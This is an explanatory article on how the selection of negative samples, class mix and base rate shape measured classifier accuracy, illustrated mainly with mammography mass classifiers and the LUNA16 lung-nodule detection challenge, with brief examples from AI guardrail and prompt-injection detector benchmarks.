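# How the Choice of Negative Samples Changes Measured Accuracy

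## Test sets, negative samples and accuracy measures

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, usually those that have some property and those that lack it. Researchers measure its accuracy by running it on a test set, a collection of items whose true class they already know, and counting the errors. Items with the property are called positives, and items without it are called negatives, or negative samples. Testers tend to use all the positives they can get because positives are usually scarce, but negatives are nearly unlimited, so testers have to choose which ones to include. The measured accuracy depends on that choice. This problem arises in medical imaging, drug screening, recommendation systems and the filters that screen prompts to AI chatbots.

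Chan, Wei and colleagues (1995), in *Computer-aided classification of mammographic masses and normal tissue*, developed a program to tell a breast mass from normal tissue on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. They used 168 mammograms, each showing a mass that had been biopsied. On each mammogram, a radiologist located the mass and picked three areas of normal tissue: the densest, one mixed and one fatty. The program analysed a region of interest (ROI) at each location, a square of 256 by 256 pixels, about 2.5 cm on a side, which gave 168 positives and 504 negatives. For each ROI it computed texture features, numbers that describe how the grey levels of nearby pixels are related, and combined them into a single score using a weighted sum. On ROIs held back from training, the score reached an area under the ROC curve (defined below) of 0.82.

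The radiologist sensibly sampled normal squares from three kinds of tissue, because the classifier was supposed to work for all breast types. All 504 squares came from films that also showed a mass. The radiologist could instead have picked only dense tissue, chosen locations at random, used places that another program had mistaken for masses, or included mammograms without a mass. Each alternative would have produced a different set of negatives and quite possibly a different score for the same classifier.

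Chan and colleagues intended the classifier to separate true from false detections within a larger diagnostic system, where a detection program would mark the regions to classify. The radiologist's squares were substitutes for those regions, which makes the choice harder to justify.

### A two-stage detection system

The larger system has two stages. The LUNA16 challenge, a public competition to find lung nodules (small spots that may be early cancer) on CT scans, shows how they fit together. Setio, Traverso and colleagues (2016), in *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules*, describe the design. The competition used 888 scans with 1,186 nodules, each at least 3 mm across and marked by at least three of four radiologists. A typical system works through a scan like this:

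1. Software standardizes the image, reduces noise and restricts the search to the lungs.
2. A candidate detector, the first stage, runs over the whole lung and marks anything that might be a nodule. Its rules are permissive. One of the five detectors in the competition keeps points within the density range of faint nodules, strips away thin structures such as vessels, groups the remaining points into connected clumps and drops clumps smaller than 34 cubic millimetres.
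3. The marks form a list of candidate regions. Setio and colleagues pooled the lists of all five detectors and merged marks closer than 5 mm to each other. They ended up with 754,975 candidates, about 850 per scan.
4. A second classifier takes a small piece of the image around each candidate and gives it a score.
5. The system keeps the candidates that score above a threshold, and these are the final marks that a radiologist sees.

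The first stage limits the second. The pooled list covered 1,166 of the 1,186 nodules (98.3%), and no second-stage classifier can recover the other 20. The best single entry, CUMedVis, levelled off at the same 98.3%.

The first stage also supplies the negatives for the second, and detectors differ a lot in what they supply. M5L produced about 22 candidates per scan and covered 77% of the nodules, while ETROCAD produced 333 per scan and covered 93%. Almost all of these candidates are normal tissue. A second-stage classifier would have to reject different things depending on which detector's candidates it was tested on. M5L's shorter list probably contains normal tissue that looks more like nodules, though the competition did not test this.

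### Two senses of "false positive"

Engineers call the second stage "false positive reduction", but "false positive" can mean two things. It usually means that the classifier under test wrongly flagged a normal region. It can also mean a normal region that is in the test set because an earlier program wrongly flagged it.

Wei, Chan and colleagues (1997), in *False-positive reduction technique for detection of masses on digital mammograms*, used the phrase in the second sense. They built one data set with hand-picked normal regions and another whose normal regions came from a detection program "as false-positive detections", and the classifier's score differed between the two. The regions in the second set were errors of the detection program, and the test measured whether the classifier got them wrong too.

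Suppose the detector marks the crossing of two blood vessels as a possible mass. This is a false positive of the detector, so the crossing enters the test set. If the second classifier then gives it a low score and rejects it, it is a true negative of the classifier. The labels don't conflict, because they describe two different programs. The term "extracted false positive" distinguishes the test item from an error by the classifier under test. A test set of 500 extracted false positives contains 500 negatives, and the classifier might get them all right.

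Both senses assume that the region really is normal, and that judgement depends on the reference labels. Setio and colleagues took the 222 highest-scoring apparent false positives from their best combined system and showed the plausible ones to four expert readers. At least three of the four readers, the same majority that the original labels had required, accepted 69 of them as nodules of 3 mm or more.

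### The accuracy measures

Suppose a classifier runs on a test set the same size as Michigan's and flags every region that scores above a threshold. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 126 (true positives) | 42 (false negatives) | 168 |
| Normal tissue | 84 (false positives) | 420 (true negatives) | 504 |

Sensitivity is the share of positives that the classifier flags, here 126/168 = 75%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags, 84/504 = 16.7%. Specificity is the share of negatives that it correctly leaves unflagged, 420/504 = 83.3%, so it always equals one minus the FPR. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 126/210 = 60%. Accuracy in the narrow sense is the share of all items that the classifier gets right, 546/672 = 81%, which is only about six points above the 75% that a program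 would score by flagging nothing. At a fixed threshold, sensitivity is the only one of these five measures that does not depend on the negatives.

All five also belong to one threshold. A lower threshold catches more masses and raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the whole trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the FPR as the threshold moves; Flach (2016), in *ROC Analysis*, defines the method through the relationship between sensitivity and specificity. The area under the curve, AUC or in medical papers A<sub>z</sub>, condenses the curve to one number. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive scores above a randomly drawn negative, with ties counting half:

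AUC = P(score of positive > score of negative) + ½ P(scores equal)

Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The Michigan result of 0.82 means that a randomly chosen mass scored higher than a randomly chosen normal region about 82% of the time. The normal regions were the three that the radiologist picked.

These definitions work when the test set is a list of separate items. Nobody can count the normal places in a whole scan, so the FPR has no denominator. Researchers instead plot sensitivity against the average number of wrong marks (false positives) per image, which gives a free-response ROC (FROC) curve. The lung competition's overall score was the average sensitivity at seven points on this curve, from one false positive per eight scans to eight per scan.

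The measures can be converted into one another using the candidate list. One false positive per scan is 888 errors among some 750,000 negative candidates, an FPR of about 0.1%. At that rate, CUMedVis found 97.2% of the nodules, roughly 1,153 of them, so its precision was about 56%. Precision was this low despite the small FPR because the negatives outnumber the nodules by hundreds to one.

False positives per image can also mislead when the test set is a list of selected regions. The invented table has 84 false positives on 168 mammograms, or 0.5 per image. This figure isn't comparable with one for a full detection system, because the classifier could raise at most three false alarms per mammogram.

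Measured accuracy also depends on the unit of counting. *Examining the effectiveness of a deep learning-based computer-aided breast cancer detection system* reports a sensitivity of 95.5% per lesion and a specificity of 2.2% per breast for a program that reads breast ultrasound. The specificity is so low because a healthy breast counts as a true negative only if it has no marks at all, and the program made 28.1 false marks per breast on average. Specificity per region would have been far higher, but there is no agreed way to count the regions in a breast.

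Studies also use different rules to separate hits from false positives. Setio and colleagues counted a mark as a hit if it fell within one nodule radius of the nodule's centre. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* required the centre of the proposed lesion to fall inside a reference box, while *Independent Component Analysis to Detect Clustered Microcalcification Breast Cancers* counted any overlap with the annotated region. Hadjiiski, Cha and colleagues, in *AAPM Task Group Report 273*, a set of recommendations from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, warn that the same system will perform differently under different rules.

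Setio and colleagues also excluded marks on "irrelevant findings", so these counted neither for nor against a system. These findings were 1,104 nodules that fewer than three radiologists had marked, 11,509 annotations of nodules under 3 mm and 19,004 annotations of other abnormalities. There were good reasons to exclude them, since radiologists disagree about what a nodule is and a mark on a real abnormality is hardly a false alarm. But the rule removes from the negatives many of the things that look most like nodules, which probably raises every entrant's score.

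### Four sources of negatives

People can choose or write the negatives by hand, as the Michigan radiologist did. This lets them make sure the set covers every kind of case they think matters.

A random sample reflects the pool it is drawn from. Random squares from a mammogram would reflect the make-up of the breast, while random negatives from a detector's candidate list would be a sample of its mistakes. In stratified sampling, testers divide the pool into groups and draw randomly from each, which lets them set the proportions. A single test set can also use different methods to select images and the regions within them. The Michigan radiologists drew their mammograms at random from patient files, subject to two conditions (a biopsy-proven mass and no visible grid lines), and then one of them chose the regions on each film by eye.

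With automatic extraction, a program picks the negatives, by a rule or through its own errors, so the set changes whenever the program does. According to LUNA16's *Data* page, the first candidate list came from three detectors and had 551,065 candidates covering 1,120 nodules. The organizers later replaced it with the longer list from five detectors. The LUNA16 leaderboard puts an asterisk beside entries that used the old list, which is sensible because they were tested on different candidates.

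The last source is an unselected series of real cases, meaning every patient seen in a given period. Hadjiiski and colleagues call consecutive cases from several sites the best way to get results that hold up in the clinic. However, screening mammography finds cancer in only about 0.5% of examinations, so a team would need about 17,000 consecutive examinations to collect the 85 malignant masses in the Michigan set. Many developers instead settle for a convenience sample, meaning whatever cases they have at hand, and Hadjiiski and colleagues ask them to be very careful about what they claim from it.

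### Choosing negatives for training and for testing

Developers first need negatives to train the classifier, and the choice of these negatives changes the classifier itself. They then need negatives to test the finished classifier, and this choice changes only its measured accuracy.

The lung competition kept the choice of training samples fairly separate from the choice of test samples. CADIMI trained on all the nodules plus 20,000 randomly drawn negatives in each pass through the data. DIAG CONVNET filled its training batches with equal numbers of nodules and negatives, and CUMedVis made extra copies of the nodules by shifting and rotating them. These choices didn't change the test set, because every entrant to the second-stage contest had to score the same full list of candidates. Differences in score therefore reflected differences between classifiers.

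Hadjiiski and colleagues recommend dividing data into three separate portions, one for training, one for tuning settings, and a test set that developers ideally use only once. They accept enriched samples for training when unenriched data would contain too few positives to learn from, but they want the test set to represent the intended use. A classifier trained on a lopsided sample may still be good, but only a representative test set can show whether it is.

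Many studies change the training and test data together. A team assembles a new data set, trains a classifier on half of it and tests on the other half. If the score differs from the score on an older data set, the difference may come from a change in the classifier's quality, the test's difficulty, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the two scores alone.

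## How the mix of negatives determines the score

Changing the negatives in a test set can change a fixed classifier's score. The size of the change depends on the negative mix, which is the share of each kind of negative in the test set, and on how well the classifier classifies each kind.

### The false-positive rate as a weighted average

Take a test set with 1,000 negatives, 900 of them easy and 100 of them hard. A hard negative resembles the positives closely enough that classifiers often get it wrong, like a dense knot of normal tissue that looks like a mass. Suppose the classifier flags 1% of the easy negatives and 10% of the hard ones. It raises 9 + 10 = 19 false alarms, an FPR of 1.9%. The same count works for any number of kinds. If w<sub>k</sub> is the share of kind k among the negatives and FPR<sub>k</sub> is the classifier's rate on that kind, then

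FPR = w<sub>1</sub> × FPR<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> × FPR<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>K</sub> × FPR<sub>K</sub>

The classifier's false positive rates on easy and hard negatives are fixed, but the testers choose the proportion of each in the test set. The same classifier could therefore get any overall FPR from 1% (all easy) to 10% (all hard).

The formula follows from counting, so it holds exactly within any one test set. Applying the rates to a different test set assumes that its hard negatives are about as hard as those in the original. This assumption is safer for a narrow category of negatives than for a broad one like "normal tissue".

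*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) gives real figures of this kind for HERALD, a guardrail classifier that labels prompts to an AI system as harmful or harmless. One version, which uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, wrongly flagged 5.3% of the prompts in Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. It flagged 2.2% of the questions in TruthfulQA, under 1% in two other sets, and none in the remaining three, which include one of code and one of maths problems. The paper averages the seven sets with equal weights and gets a specificity of 98.8%, or an FPR of 1.2%. Equal weights are just one possible mix. If 70% of a service's harmless traffic looked like Alpaca and the other six kinds made up 5% each, the FPR would be 3.9%. A service that handled only code and maths would have hardly any false alarms.

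### The same average for AUC

AUC follows the same rule as long as the positives stay the same. One can draw the random negative in its definition in two steps: first pick a kind, with probability w<sub>k</sub>, then pick a negative of that kind. Once the kind is settled, the positive wins with probability AUC<sub>k</sub>, the AUC against that kind alone. Averaging over the kinds gives

AUC = w<sub>1</sub> × AUC<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> × AUC<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>K</sub> × AUC<sub>K</sub>

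A classifier with an AUC of 0.98 against easy negatives and 0.70 against hard ones has an overall AUC of 0.95 when a tenth of the negatives are hard and 0.84 when half are.

Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, measured a case in which the score depended almost entirely on the mix. They had a language model answer school maths problems, and an answer counted as a success only if it was correct and its result was in a box. A separate classifier checked only the format. The negatives were therefore either unboxed answers or boxed answers with the wrong result. The format classifier had an AUC of 0.997 against unboxed answers. Against boxed wrong answers its AUC was 0.507, about what guessing would give, because it did not check the maths. At first only 16% of the negatives were boxed, so the formula predicts an overall AUC of 0.84 × 0.997 + 0.16 × 0.507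 = 0.92, which matches the measured value.

After further training, the language model almost always used the box, and 96% of the remaining failures were boxed wrong answers. The format classifier's overall AUC fell to 0.51, even though its AUC against unboxed answers was still 0.995. A perfect format checker would have dropped just as far, from 0.922 to 0.519, because it gives every boxed answer the same score and AUC counts each tie as half.

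A tester cannot calculate the separate AUCs from the overall AUC alone, even knowing the exact mix of negatives. Cieślak and Łubiński prove that when 96% of the negatives are boxed and the overall AUC is 0.51, the AUC against unboxed answers could be anything from 0 to 1. Two test sets with different known mixes would let the tester calculate both AUCs, provided the scores within each kind of negative stay the same.

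### When the ranking of two classifiers reverses

Changing the mix of negatives can change which classifier scores higher. This matters more than if every classifier's score rose or fell together, which would leave the ranking the same. Suppose classifiers A and B have the same sensitivity. A wrongly flags 0.1% of easy negatives and 30% of hard ones, while B wrongly flags 1% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones.

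| Share of hard negatives | FPR of A | FPR of B | Fewer false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 1.01% | A |
| 4.3% | 1.39% | 1.39% | Equal |
| 10% | 3.09% | 1.90% | B |

B is worse than A by 0.9 percentage points on easy negatives and better by 20 points on hard ones. The two classifiers tie when the share of hard negatives, w, satisfies 0.9 × (1 − w) = 20 × w, which gives w = 0.9/20.9, or about 4.3%. A team that tested on a random sample of ordinary cases would probably choose A, and a team that tested on difficult cases would choose B, even if both calculated accuracy correctly. B is the better choice only if hard negatives make up more than about 4.3% of the negatives in actual use.

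Cieślak and Łubiński derive the same crossover for AUC and show it in text data. They used online comments labelled for emotion and defined the positives as comments that were neither annoyed nor grateful. One classifier, the specialist, scored only the absence of annoyance. A rival added a score for the absence of gratitude. The specialist was better at telling annoyed comments from the rest, with an AUC of 0.679 against 0.570. On the full test, however, 52% of the negatives were grateful but not annoyed, which is above the 12.6% crossover given by the formula, and the specialist got 0.442 against the rival's 0.681. They picked this pair of emotions after the fact to demonstrate the effect, so the example doesn't show how common such reversals are.

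If one classifier scores higher than another on every kind of negative, it also scores higher under every mix, because both overall scores are averages with the same weights.

This guarantee fails if the positives change along with the negatives, as they do when a test set pools data from several hospitals. Many of the pairs used to compute the AUC then compare a positive from one hospital with a negative from another. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) splits the overall AUC for two groups into four terms, two for comparisons within a group and two for comparisons across groups.

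The cross-group terms can make the pooled AUC much lower than the AUC within each group. Suppose a classifier scores negatives 4 and positives 5 at one hospital, 8 and 9 at a second, and 12 and 13 at a third. Its AUC is 1 at every hospital. If the three hospitals contribute equally to a pool, a random positive and a random negative come from the same hospital a third of the time. In the remaining pairs, the item from the hospital with the higher scores always ranks higher, so the positive outranks the negative only half the time. The pooled AUC is therefore 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.67. A second classifier with an AUC of only 0.71 at each hospital, but with scores on one common scale, would have a higher pooled AUC despite being worse at every hospital.

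The example adapts a construction from *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026), which also looks for such reversals in real data. The paper compares 35 methods of estimating whether a language model's answer is wrong, using answers from four tasks. In 239 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method won on all four tasks. A search for worst-case mixes of the tasks found one that made the winner lose overall in 66 of those 239 pairs. Many of these reversals depended on how answers were marked as right or wrong. All 66 disappeared when each method's scores were put on a common scale across tasks, so the problem is partly fixable. It is also a different problem from a change in the negatives alone.

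### More negatives, and the base rate

Testers can also add negatives without changing the mix. The shares w<sub>k</sub> stay the same, so the expected FPR and AUC stay the same too. But precision falls. The invented test in the previous section had 168 masses and 504 normal regions, with 126 correct flags and 84 false alarms. Another 504 normal regions of the same kinds would add about 84 more false alarms. The FPR would still be 16.7%, but precision would drop from 60% to 126/294 = 43%. Accuracy in the narrow sense would rise slightly, from 81% to 82%, while a program that flagged nothing would go from 75% to 86% and overtake the classifier. (Measures that use an item's rank in a list, as in tests of recommendation systems, also change with the number of negatives.)

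Precision depends on just three quantities:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is the share of positives among the items the classifier judges. Testers set this share in a test set by choosing how many negatives to include, while in use it depends on how often positives occur. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, checked the formula on simulated data. He used a classifier's results on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives to calculate what its precision should be with a tenth as many positives, then compared this with an actual test on 500 positives and 5,000 negatives. The calculated and measured curves agreed closely.

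The effect is severe when positives are rare. If half of 100,000 items are positive, a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and an FPR of 1% makes 45,000 correct flags and 500 false ones, a precision of 98.9%. If 0.1% are positive, it makes 90 correct flags and 999 false ones, a precision of 8.3%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which works through this case for defences against AI-driven fraud, calculates that cutting the FPR to 0.1% raises the precision substantially, but only to 47.4%.

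The formula is easier to use in terms of odds:

correct flags / false flags = (sensitivity / FPR) × (positives / negatives)

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors for prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text that an AI system reads. One detector had a precision of 89.3% with 9 harmless inputs per attack, 43.1% with 99, and 7.0% with 999. Its ratio of sensitivity to FPR was about 75 in all three cases. Another detector had a ratio of about 39 and a lower precision each time (81.3%, 28.4% and 3.8%). At fixed thresholds, changing the base rate never changes which of two classifiers has the higher precision, because it multiplies both ratios by the same number.

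In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect made-up citations, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4.0% at a base rate of 2%, which means that a fake citation was only about twice as likely to be flagged as a real one. *HALLMARK* concludes that the order of tools on a benchmark stays the same at any base rate in use. This is true if the FPRs stay the same, but a new setting usually brings a new mix of negatives as well as a new base rate. The real citations in a journal's submissions, for example, may differ from those in the benchmark, in which case the FPRs change and the order can flip, as with A and B above.

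The two effects also compound. The table gives the precision of A and B at a base rate of 0.1%, assuming both have 90% sensitivity.

| Share of hard negatives | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 41% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

A team that measured A's FPR on the harder set and put it into the precision formula would expect about 35 flags for each real positive. If only 0.1% of the negatives in use were hard, it would see between two and three. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* warns that deliberately difficult harmless cases can overstate the FPR on ordinary traffic. It recommends calculating precision with an FPR that fits the traffic, which testers can estimate by reweighting the test set. It also recommends giving precision over a range of base rates, since people rarely know the true one. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020)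 proposes plotting precision against the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, reports precision at a stated base rate rather than at the ratio in its test set.

### Two-stage systems

In a two-stage system the results of the stages multiply:

overall sensitivity = detector's sensitivity × classifier's sensitivity on the positives that the detector marked

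false positives per image = negative candidates per image × classifier's FPR

In the lung nodule competition, the pooled list contained 98.3% of the nodules. CUMedVis kept 98.9% of those at one false positive per scan, so its overall sensitivity was 97.2% (0.983 × 0.989).

The multiplication is exact only if testers measure the classifier's sensitivity on the positives that the detector marked. If they measure it on all positives, they have to assume that the two stages' misses are independent, and the competition data give reason to doubt this. Setio and colleagues report that the five detectors individually missed between 7% and 68% of the nodules. If those misses had been independent, all five would have missed about one nodule in the whole collection, but they all missed 20. Some nodules were hard for all five detectors to find, and a classifier may well miss the same ones.

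The number of false positives equals the second stage's FPR times the number of negatives the first stage passes to it, so the FPR means little without the first stage's output. *AttentNet* (2024) reports 753,809 negatives on the pooled list, about 849 per scan. The equivalent numbers for single detectors can be calculated from their candidate counts.

| First stage | Nodules covered | Negative candidates per scan | False positives per scan if the classifier's FPR is 1% | FPR needed for one false positive per scan |
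|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5L | 76.8% | 21 | 0.2 | 4.7% |
| ETROCAD | 92.9% | 332 | 3.3 | 0.30% |
| All five pooled | 98.3% | 849 | 8.5 | 0.12% |

The same FPR of 1% could mean one false mark in every five scans or more than eight in each scan.

The table holds the classifier's FPR fixed for simplicity. In practice the FPR would change with the detector, because each detector supplies a different mix of easy and hard negatives. Suppose a strict detector passes 20 negatives per image, all hard, to classifier B. B flags 10% of them, which makes 2 false marks per image. The engineers then loosen the detector, and it passes 180 easy negatives as well. B flags 1% of those, so the total rises to 3.8 false marks per image. B's FPR falls from 10% to 1.9%, about a fifth of what it was, even though the radiologist has nearly twice as many false marks to dismiss.

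AUC has the same weakness, since the extra easy candidates raise it too. A detector that misses the difficult positives can also inflate the second stage's measured sensitivity, because positives that never reach the classifier don't count against it. Comparing second-stage classifiers from different papers therefore requires knowing how many candidates per image each one received and what share of the actual positives those candidates included.

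### Sampling error

These formulas give expected values, but results on a real test set also vary by chance. If 84 of 504 negatives are false alarms, the FPR is 16.7%, with a 95% margin of error of about ±3.3 percentage points, assuming the negatives are independent.

The usual margin breaks down when the classifier makes no errors at all, because it shrinks to zero. A perfect score on the negatives doesn't show that the FPR is zero. If the true FPR is p, then n independent negatives all pass with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So

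upper bound on the FPR ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* extends the bound to other confidence levels, such as about 4.6/n at 99%.

Even with no false alarms among 504 negatives, the true FPR could be as high as 0.6%. At a base rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%, precision would then be 13%. To show that the FPR is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 negatives with no errors.

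HERALD's perfect scores are stronger evidence of a low FPR on some test sets than on others, because the sets differ in size. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 maths problems, so if the researchers used all of them, zero errors puts the FPR on such problems below about 0.2%. The Llama version also made no errors on MT-Bench, but that set has only 80 questions, so the upper bound is nearly 4%. A version that uses a different language model scored 98.8% on MT-Bench, probably because it wrongly flagged one question.

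The bound also assumes that the negatives are independent, and negatives from the same image often aren't. The 504 normal squares in the first Michigan study came from 168 mammograms, three from each. If the three squares from each mammogram were always classified the same way, the test would contain only 168 independent negatives, and the bound after a perfect score would be 1.8% instead of 0.6%. Extracted false positives can cluster far more. *A 3D Probabilistic Deep Learning System for Detection and Diagnosis* (2019) describes a lung detector that produced 19.7 false candidates per scan on average. A small number of patients accounted for most of them, so thousands of such candidates may provide little more information than a few dozen patients.

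A larger sample reduces the error due to chance, but it can't correct the mix. The bound applies to the mix the tester sampled, and each kind of negative has its own bound with its own n, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for subgroups of patients in drug trials. Suppose 0.1% of ordinary negatives are hard and a tester draws 3,000 at random. The classifier flags none, so its FPR on ordinary cases is probably below 0.1%. But the sample contains only about three hard negatives, and a classifier that flags 60% of hard negatives would still have a 6% chance of flagging none of the three. To lower the bound for hard negatives to 3%, the tester needs 100 of them, and a random sample would have to include about 100,000 negatives to contain that many.

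## Hand-picked and automatically extracted regions in mammography

Chan and colleagues expected a second-stage classifier's usefulness to depend on the kind of false positive it receives. They pointed out that different detection programs, and human observers, may produce different kinds. Two years later the same Michigan group compared normal regions picked by a person with those picked by a program.

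### Two sets of normal regions

Wei and colleagues randomly divided 168 digitized mammograms into equal training and test groups, and built two data sets from them. The "manual" set followed the group's 1995 method of hand-picking one mass and three normal regions (dense, mixed and fatty) from each mammogram. The "hybrid" set used the same masses, but its normal regions were false positives that a detection program had extracted. The two sets therefore differed only in their negatives.

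The detection program used a filter called density-weighted contrast enhancement (DWCE). According to *An adaptive density-weighted contrast enhancement filter for mammographic breast mass detection* (1996), the filter makes structures in the mammogram stand out so that a simple edge detector can outline them. The program then classifies each outlined object using measurements of its shape.

The second-stage classifier used texture features. Wei and colleagues applied a wavelet transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine detail, and computed "global" features over the whole region. They also computed "local" features from the suspicious object and the areas around it. As in 1995, they used linear discriminant analysis to combine the most useful features into one score.

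With both kinds of feature, the average test A<sub>z</sub> was 0.92 on the manual set and 0.96 on the hybrid set. The normal regions that the program extracted by mistake were easier to tell from masses than the hand-picked ones. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of the masses would wrongly flag about 24% of the hand-picked normal regions and 12% of the extracted ones.

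One might expect the opposite. A detection program marks regions that resemble masses by its criteria, so its false positives should be harder to distinguish from real masses than hand-picked regions that include plain fatty tissue.

The gap could be partly luck. Wei and colleagues do report a statistically significant improvement, but it is the improvement from combining global and local features over using either kind alone. It says nothing about manual against hybrid. A common approximation for the standard error of an AUC, due to Hanley and McNeil, gives a rough check. The test half of the manual set had 84 masses and 252 normal regions. If the hybrid test half was the same size, the standard errors are about 0.021 and 0.015, and the gap of 0.04 is about 1.5 standard errors of the difference. If the average covers both halves, each used once for testing, the gap is about 2.2 standard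 errors. (The calculation ignores the fact that both sets share their masses, which makes the comparison more precise, and that regions from one film resemble each other, which makes it less so.)

An earlier experiment by the same group shows roughly how much A<sub>z</sub> can vary with the split of the data. Chan and colleagues randomly split their 168 masses into halves twice, keeping each film's normal regions in the same half as its mass. The best average test A<sub>z</sub> was 0.823 with one split and 0.810 with the other. A gap of 0.04 is about three times that difference, so it is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

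The gain from replacing the normal regions is also large enough to matter. The 1995 classifier scored 0.82, apparently on hand-picked regions from the same films, and two years of work on better features raised this to 0.92. Replacing the normal regions added another 0.04, two-fifths as much, without any new method for recognising a mass.

### Why the program's errors may have been easier

The gap may arise partly because the radiologist deliberately included dense tissue, which is bright on a mammogram, as masses are. A third of the manual negatives were the densest region on their film. If the classifier separated masses perfectly from mixed and fatty tissue, the averaging formula for AUC gives an AUC against dense tissue of 3 × 0.92 − 2 = 0.76. If one in six negatives in a hybrid set were that hard and the classifier separated the rest perfectly, its AUC would be 0.96, so halving the share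 of difficult regions would be enough to explain the whole gap.

The program may have supplied fewer regions of dense tissue than the radiologist. A radiologist who is asked for the densest tissue on every film has to supply it, even on a film where the program would have found nothing suspicious. The program could also mark small, sharply bounded structures in tissue that is otherwise easy to classify.

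The program and the classifier also used different features. If the hybrid regions had passed DWCE's shape test, they resembled masses in outline, but not necessarily in texture. The radiologist's selection by density was probably closer to what the classifier measured. A detector's errors are hard for the second stage to classify only to the extent that the same features mislead both stages, and Wei and colleagues' two stages may have complemented each other. If so, the higher score would reflect a real advantage in a working system.

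The classifier may instead have learned how the regions were cut out. In the manual set, a person positioned every region, but in the hybrid set, a person positioned the masses and a program positioned the normal regions. If the program tends to centre its regions on the brightest point, while the radiologist centres a mass by eye, a classifier could use the position of that point to tell the classes apart without learning anything about tissue.

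This is a particular concern for the local features, because they depend on an object and its surroundings. Every extracted region contains an object, since that is why the program marked it, but a hand-picked patch of fatty tissue may not. Local features could therefore measure a real structure in one set and an arbitrary patch in the other. This could raise or lower either score, and it is hard to guess which.

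One could check for such effects by letting the program extract the masses too. *Automated detection of breast masses on mammograms using adaptive contrast enhancement* (1996) describes a Michigan system that did this. DWCE found the candidates, and a texture classifier then separated masses from normal tissue. The group tested the system on two independent sets of 84 mammograms, using each in turn for training and testing. It produced about 4.4 false positives per image at 90% sensitivity and 2.3 at 80%.

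We can't tell from these figures whether the 0.96 was inflated, because converting them to an A<sub>z</sub> requires the number of candidates per image. But they do show how different the working conditions are. The system still had 4.4 false positives per image after the texture classifier had filtered the candidates, while the manual test set had only three negatives per image before any classification. Raising the sensitivity from 80% to 90% added 2.1 false positives per image, or about 21 for each additional mass detected if every image had one mass.

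### Refitting the classifier

The third possible explanation is that the two tests used different classifiers. Wei and colleagues apparently fitted a new linear discriminant to each data set, so the features and their weights would have changed along with the negatives.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a single texture measurement is about 1 in fatty tissue, 3 in mixed tissue, 5 in masses and 7 in dense tissue. A linear classifier fitted to masses and equal numbers of the three kinds of normal tissue does best by giving higher scores to higher values. Masses then score above fatty and mixed tissue but below dense tissue, so the AUC is 0.67. Now suppose the negatives are instead the detection program's errors, which all have a value of 7. The refitted classifier gives higher scores to lower values and has an AUC of 1, while the old classifier would have an AUC of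 0 on the same regions.

In this example, the extracted regions are easy for a classifier fitted to them and impossible for one fitted to hand-picked regions. Real features would be less clear-cut, but the example shows why a higher score on the hybrid set doesn't mean that its negatives would be easier for every classifier, or even for the one that scored 0.92.

Refitting may have helped. Chan and colleagues note that a linear discriminant, which is a weighted sum of features, is optimal when the features of each class follow a multivariate normal distribution and the two classes have equal covariance matrices, meaning that their features vary together in the same way. Three kinds of normal tissue deliberately chosen to differ are unlikely to follow one such distribution. A detection program that applies one rule everywhere may produce a more uniform class, which a linear discriminant can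 separate more easily.

Training one classifier on manual regions and another on hybrid regions, then testing both on held-back regions of each kind, would separate the two effects. If the classifier trained on manual regions scored about 0.96 on the hybrid test regions, those regions would be easier even without refitting. If it scored 0.92 or less and only the classifier trained on hybrid regions reached 0.96, refitting would explain the higher score.

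Feature selection needs the same care. In the 1995 study, Chan and colleagues used all 672 regions to choose their texture features, along with the distance between compared pixels and the number of grey levels, and only then split the regions into training and test halves. The final weights came from the training half alone, but the test negatives had already influenced the design. The effect was probably modest because there were only eight candidate features. A larger pool is more likely to contain features that happen to suit a particular set of negatives.

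Developers of a working system don't necessarily need to separate these effects, because they will fit the classifier to the regions it has to judge. Chan and colleagues recommended doing so by training on masses and false positives from representative cases in the intended application. For such a system, a matched hybrid test is more informative than the manual one, provided the program also cuts out the masses. But developers can't assume that results for one kind of region apply to the other. Chan and colleagues suggested running their classifier at a sensitivity of 95%, where it would discard about 40% of normal regions. Those regions were hand-picked, so the share of a detector's false positives that the classifier would discard could be higher or lower.

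They also proposed a second use: a radiologist at a viewing station would locate a region and ask the program about it. Hand-picked negatives seem more appropriate for that use, although a radiologist would ask about places that look doubtful and have little reason to ask about the fattiest tissue on the film.

### More normal regions for each mass

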